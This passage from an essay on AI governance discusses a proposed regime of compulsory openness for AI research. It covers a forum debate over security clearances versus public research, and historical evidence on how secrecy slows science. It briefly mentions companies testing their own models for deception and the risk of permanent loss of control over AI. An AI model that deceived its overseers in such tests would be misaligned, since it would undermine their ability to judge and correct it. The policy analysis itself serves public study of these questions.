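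Companies would also lose very valuable property. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then reveals them. A company that hands over information knowing that the law allows disclosure has a much weaker claim. Congress could therefore make openness a condition of using the inspected data centres, but the government might have to pay a lot to open up methods that companies already hold. The METR staff member doubts that governments will adopt compulsory openness, partly because the United States would also give up much of its lead over China. The staff member expects a more limited system of outside audits.

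Compulsory openness could discourage some safety research. A company that tests its own model for deception would have to publish any embarrassing results, and the project concedes that companies might run fewer such tests or choose tests that make them look good.

Readers also objected that new methods might make existing open-weight models, which are already outside any inspected data centre, dangerous. They added that governments could not reverse the policy once the methods were public. A cautious government could instead begin with filtered transparency and open up later.

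One reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress even if all research were public. In his example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. India's regulator has approved it. Some academics feel the model has also become smarter, although standard tests don't show it, and they write to the American regulator, which is already dealing with complaints about bias, persuasion and a data centre that harms fish. A reviewer reading the paper before publication would have even less evidence that the model had become smarter.

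### The argument over clearances and penalties

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong, an online forum, argued that the plan had secrecy the wrong way round. Kokotajlo had said its rules were mostly about what people may do with giant computing clusters, while the ideas themselves would have to be public. The commenter thought that open research would probably produce a learning algorithm efficient enough to create a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that rules about data centres could not then prevent a disaster. He quoted a researcher who expected tens of thousands of groups or people to be able to train a superintelligence once somebody had found the right approach.

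He wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, who would sign documents acknowledging that spreading it was a serious crime. He cited American secrecy about radar and nuclear weapons, and the Invention Secrecy Act, as precedents. He accepted that ordinary American secrecy would push China to invest more, so he proposed that Chinese officials and researchers be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. He expected research to slow drastically and regarded this as most of the benefit.

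Kokotajlo replied that such rules would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' safety arguments. He also thought that restricting speech was generally bad. He remained open to stricter rules if governments had the will to impose them and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

The commenter put little value on better public debate, because he wanted a ban on all new models. He wrote that people had heard the argument that AI is dangerous for twenty years, and that those who still rejected it would not change their minds after reading more research. He put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98 per cent if the leading companies carried on as they were.

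Another participant asked what would hold the agreement together if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, since each could run it in secret. The commenter had no real answer. He thought humanity would still probably die out within three years, but that any delay left time for a rescue he couldn't foresee. His one guess was space aliens. His plan would delay the discovery of such an algorithm but do little once it was found.

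Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers could find such an algorithm without large clusters. Another participant, defending Plan A, claimed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That seems too high if it means that small groups can't discover the methods, since the Transformer was trained on eight chips and the analysis Scher cites of recent methods also suggests otherwise. The claim is more plausible if it means that the methods help mainly in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer.

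Past experience therefore partly supports both men. Researchers have found important methods on small machines, but developers have needed big ones to turn them into powerful models. The commenter fears a method that could be both discovered and turned into a powerful model without big machines. Such a method may be possible, since the human brain learns on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how close researchers are to finding it. Even in the scenario, a fundamentally new approach would reach covert projects immediately, and nobody could undo this.

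One contributor to the scenario would rather leave algorithms alone and sharply restrict the supply of chips, which he thinks would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This avoids having to judge papers, but it does not protect against a method that runs on modest hardware.

### What open exchange is worth to science

The commenter also argued that most technical progress comes from people giving their ideas away, and that stopping them would slow progress more than any other available measure. The First World War provides a test of this, because it cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the effects in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). After the war, Allied scientists kept the other side out of many international conferences and organisations, and the formal boycott lasted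 until 1926.

After 1914, scientists cited recent work from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike. To measure the effect on discovery, Iaria and colleagues used pre-war citations to identify which scientists had relied on leading research from abroad and which on leading research from their own country. The war disrupted both groups, but those who had relied on foreign research also lost access to much of the work they built on.

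After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals than the second and produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations. It also introduced fewer new scientific terms, and later patents used those terms less often. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

A much shorter restriction also had lasting effects. Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) compared human genes that the company Celera sequenced first with genes that the public Human Genome Project sequenced first. Celera controlled its data for at most two years, until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Later research and product development on Celera's genes was about 20 to 30 per cent lower than on the public project's genes.

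People who want faster science will read these results as a warning against secrecy, but to the commenter they are evidence that his proposal would slow research. The 1914 break was far broader than a ban on certain AI papers, since it cut off journals, meetings and personal contact in every field. The results also suggest that most of the value lies in very few papers, so a ban on those alone could slow the field considerably. But Iaria and colleagues identified the top 1 per cent by how often other scientists had cited each paper, and a review office would have to choose papers before anyone had cited them.

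The same evidence raises a problem for Plan A. Openness would weaken companies' motive to look for new methods, but it would also give every researcher far more to build on, including methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep secret. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger in AI. If the second is larger, total transparency would speed up the algorithmic progress that the plan is meant to slow, and the two governments would have to slow it by banning methods that everyone could already read about.
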